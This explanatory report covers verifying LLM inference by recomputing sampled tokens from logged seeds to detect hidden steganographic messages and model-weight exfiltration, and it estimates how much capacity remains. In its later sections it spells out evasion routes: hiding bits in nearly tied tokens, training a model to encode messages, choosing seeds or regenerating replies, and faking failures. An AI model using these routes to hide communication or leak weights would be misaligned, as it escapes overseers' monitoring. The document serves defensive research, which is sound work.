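When a sampler such as SparSamp adds too little time to measure, an investigator with a copy of the model can examine the text instead. Statistical tests on the text fail because a reply with a hidden message is no less likely than any other reply. But the sampler's random numbers come from a seed, so an investigator who also knows the seed can compute the one reply an honest system would have produced, and any other reply is a mismatch even if it looks ordinary.

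### A three-token example

Suppose a model writes three tokens, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.42, 0.81 and 0.15. For the second token, the model gives "meeting" a probability of 0.5, "call" 0.4 and "talk" 0.1. On a line from 0 to 1, "meeting" covers 0 to 0.5 and "call" covers 0.5 to 0.9, so 0.81 selects "call".

A sender wants to hide one bit in this token. To send a 0, the sender leaves the random number unchanged. To send a 1, the sender adds 0.5 and keeps the fractional part, which turns 0.81 into 0.31 and selects "meeting".

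| Position | Number from the seed | Token the verifier expects | Token sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | The | The |
| 2 | 0.81 | call | meeting |
| 3 | 0.15 | starts | starts |

A verifier who has the seed can work out that the word should be "call" and see that it is "meeting" instead. Nobody could detect this without the seed, because 0.31 is as likely a random number as 0.81.

The verifier predicts each token from the words actually sent before it, so its third prediction follows "The meeting" even if it had predicted "The call". If it used its own predictions instead, one mismatch would change the context of every later token and make the rest of the comparison useless. Like the receiver of a hidden message, the verifier can process the whole reply in one parallel pass.

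A 0 would have left the text unchanged, so a one-bit message has an even chance of escaping detection. A longer message would almost never escape, because the receiver can only tell messages apart if they produce different texts. At most one 32-bit message can therefore match the honest text, and a random message has at most a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being that one.

### Why honest reruns differ

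This argument assumes that the verifier can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. Often it can't, because of the same rounding differences that cause problems for the receiver of a hidden message. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because it would round away each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

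On a shared server, the order of additions depends on how many requests the GPU is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the GPU splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it contains four, each processor has enough work to compute whole sums, adding the numbers one after another. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on other users' requests.

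The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this varying load as the main reason that hosted models answer the same prompt differently (quoted in Willison, 2025). Different GPUs and software add to the variation. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the text. They sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies as a tree that branched wherever they diverged. Only one next token appeared at about 95 percent of the points in the tree, and two appeared at nearly all the others. On their own machine, where the load did not vary, Llama 3.1 8B had a single next token at 99.8 percent of points.

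Rounding error changes a token only when the random number falls very close to a boundary between two tokens. In the example, 0.81 is 0.09 away from the nearest boundary, too far for ordinary rounding error to matter. Had the number been 0.8999, rounding error alone might have changed the token to "talk". A verifier should therefore check both whether the tokens match and how close the random number was to a boundary.

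### Token-DiFR

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a test called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". They designed it for the Gumbel-max method, which many servers use to sample tokens. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The sampler adds a random number to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned.

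The test has five steps:

1. The provider records the prompt, the reply, the seed and the sampling settings.
2. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and reply in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and computes zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ for each token i, where ℓᵢ is its logit, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature. The token with the highest z is the expected one.
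4. The score for that position is the z of the expected token minus the z of the token in the reply. It is zero if they are the same token. The verifier caps very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

If "call" had a total of 7.42 and "meeting" had 7.41, the score for "meeting" would be 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If "meeting" had 5.20, its score would be 2.22. In tests on Qwen3-8B, about one in 1,000 honestly generated tokens scored above 0.2. When the provider used a different seed from the one it reported, one token in ten scored above 1.5.

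The wrong-seed test is the closest Karvonen and colleagues came to testing a hidden message, because a sampler that mixes encrypted bits into its random numbers also picks tokens with numbers the verifier does not expect. The table compares the token match rate with the average surprise of the text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all tokens. Measuring surprise does not require the seed.

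| Model | Tokens matching, right seed | Tokens matching, wrong seed | Surprise, right seed | Surprise, wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% | 0.37–0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95–100% | 85% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Surprise was the same with either seed, as expected when the distribution has not changed. The share of matching tokens fell by 10 to 23 percentage points. The drop was no larger because many tokens are almost certain to be chosen whatever the random numbers are.

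### How many tokens detection takes

Qwen3-30B was the hardest of the three models to check because its honest runs varied most. The scores below cover only false-alarm rates under 1 percent. A score of 50 percent is chance, and 100 percent is perfect separation from honest runs. The 4-bit copy stores the model's parameters with less precision to save memory.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit copy | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
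|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86.7% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 49.9% |
| 300 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.8% |

A single reply of a few hundred tokens is enough to expose a wrong seed, and probably also a sampler that hides bits throughout the reply. The small change in temperature went undetected because it left about 99 percent of tokens unchanged.

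A sender could also alter only a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues simulated something similar with a faulty sampler that chose 1 percent of tokens by picking at random between the two most likely, ignoring their probabilities. On Qwen3-30B, averaging the scores did not reveal the fault, but counting only the most extreme scores, roughly the top one in 10,000, separated faulty from normal runs perfectly with 10,000 tokens, or 20 replies of 500 tokens each.

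#### Comparing internal values

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. At each checked position, the provider uses a shared random matrix to compress several thousand of these values to a few numbers, such as eight. The verifier does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two short lists. The method needs no sampling seed, and on Qwen3-30B it detected the 4-bit copy almost perfectly with two tokens.

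Activation-DiFR would not detect a message hidden by a replaced sampler, because an honest model computes the same internal values from the same tokens, however those tokens were chosen. With the wrong seed, and false alarms kept below 1 percent, it scored about 51 percent, barely better than chance. It can check that the provider ran the right model, while Token-DiFR also checks how the tokens were chosen.

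### How much capacity remains

Rinberg and colleagues considered an attacker who had taken over the server that runs a model and was smuggling out the model's parameters inside ordinary replies. Such an attacker could hide information in the choice between two nearly tied tokens, because the verifier has to accept either one.

To separate rounding noise from deliberate choice, they estimate the probability that an honest server with the same seed would have produced each token, given how much rounding usually changes the logits. They then put the token in one of three classes:

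- A safe token has a high enough probability. It can carry at most log₂ A bits, where A is the number of tokens the verifier would have accepted at that position. If only one was acceptable, it carries nothing.
- A suspicious token falls below the threshold but is among the model's top few tokens by logit. With a cutoff of eight, it can carry at most 3 bits.
- A dangerous token fails both tests and could carry about 17 bits, enough to pick any token in the vocabulary.

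The middle class is meant to reduce false alarms. About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B got the worst possible probability score, but most were still near the top of the model's own ranking.

Rinberg and colleagues added up the most that any attacker could send without being flagged, rather than simulating particular attacks. For Qwen3-30B, this total was less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, so an attacker who could otherwise steal the parameters in a day would need more than 200 days. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² (1 percent), but the body of the paper gives 0.01 percent, a large difference for anyone planning to screen millions of tokens.

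Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) convert this result into bits in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Half a percent of 17 bits is 0.085, which they round to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a million tokens could carry 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), or about 2,000 words of plain English. A 500-token reply could carry 50 bits, more than the 32 bits a sender can convey by choosing the seed.

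The 200-fold reduction also overstates the effect on a careful sender. Its baseline is an attacker who can send any token, which would produce gibberish. A perfectly secure scheme cannot hide more bits than the entropy of the text. If the surprise figures above use natural logarithms, as is usual, ordinary text from Qwen3-30B has about 0.4 bits of entropy per token. The check would then reduce the capacity of such a scheme only about fourfold, from 0.4 bits per token to at most 0.1. The reduction may be greater in practice, because an attacker who exploited every close call would cause more mismatches than ordinary rounding does.

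A channel of 0.1 bits per token is narrow for one agent but large across a whole datacentre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GPUs generating 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider hidden messages in model outputs by far the largest leak that their proposed network monitor would leave open.

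### Making reruns identical

The remaining capacity exists because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. If the server and the verifier computed bit-identical probabilities, the server could not pass off a changed token as a rounding difference, and a single mismatch would be evidence of tampering.

One way to make outputs reproducible is to have the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies from Qwen3-8B this way, but generating the text took about 61.5 percent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version by the developers of the serving program SGLang that reduced the extra time to about 34 percent.

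Making one user's output reproducible can also slow down other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56 percent.

Newer methods slow the model down less. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then fill up every batch with dummy requests so that its size never changes. The GPU can then use its normal fast programs. For a batch of 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the normal programs, but fixes the batch conditions only for requests that need protection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large Chinese model, reports reproducible programs for both training and use with minimal loss of performance.

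Reproducible modes do not always work as intended. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM. The most important comparison for verification is between generating a reply one token at a time and processing the finished reply in parallel. In one SGLang configuration running Llama 3.1 8B, only 3 of 384 such comparisons matched exactly, although every comparison between batch sizes did. On the small Gemma 3 model, none of the four configurations they tested passed. Their own server, which has a formal proof of reproducibility, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It was faster than vLLM's reproducible mode but slower than SGLang's.

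These methods generally guarantee identical results only on the same type of hardware with the same software. Cankaya and colleagues suggest having the provider log the batch composition, software versions and seeds, so that a verifier can replay the computation on identical GPUs or simulate their rounding in software. Even then, a sender could fake a failure and encode a message in the point where the reply breaks off. In an 8,000-token reply, this can convey about 13 bits.

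### What the check needs and what it misses

Recomputation detects a sampler that ignores its seed, but not a hidden message produced by the model's own parameters. If training has taught a model to encode information in its choice of words, the trusted copy chooses the same words and every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Recomputation also misses secret reasoning inside the forward pass. It misses a message that an agent encrypts with a script and then copies into its reply, too, because the script's output is part of the input that the verifier replays.

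The sender must also have no influence over the seed. A sender who can choose the seed, or request new drafts until one encodes the message, can send a reply that still matches its recorded seed. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of randomness and a limited, logged number of retries. They also assume that the logs are complete and that an attacker cannot predict which replies the verifier will check.

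The verifier needs the model's parameters, so customers cannot check a closed model themselves. In principle, a provider could give them a cryptographic proof that it ran the model correctly, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a proof for 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Neither team tested the check on speculative sampling. Doing so would require the server to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model.

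A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using a temperature of zero so they did not need the seeds. Two of those that differed noticeably from the reference used an older format for the conversation and its instructions, which probably explained much of the difference.

### Cost compared with timing

For a provider that already has the model and controls the seeds, recomputation is a much more sensitive test than timing.

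| | Timing | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to detect SparSamp | About 85,000, assuming 5 ms of independent noise and a known baseline | Probably 100 to 300 |
| What the investigator needs | Honest runs under matching conditions | The model, exact inputs, seed and settings |
| Effect of a busy server | Can hide the delay or imitate it | Small rounding differences |
| Use on old records | Difficult, because nobody can recreate the load | Possible if the provider logged the seeds |
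| Use from outside | Possible for large delays | Only with the model's parameters, and the seed unless the temperature is zero |

A sender can defeat a timing test by writing a faster sampler, but that does not help against recomputation. To evade recomputation, the sender has to hide less information, either by altering fewer tokens or by altering only those where the sampler nearly chose a different token.

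Processing a finished reply in parallel is three to five times as fast as generating it, so checking every reply would add roughly a fifth to a third to the computing time for generation, plus the time needed to read the prompt again. Checking one reply in 100 would add less than 1 percent. If 1 percent of replies carried hidden messages, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.
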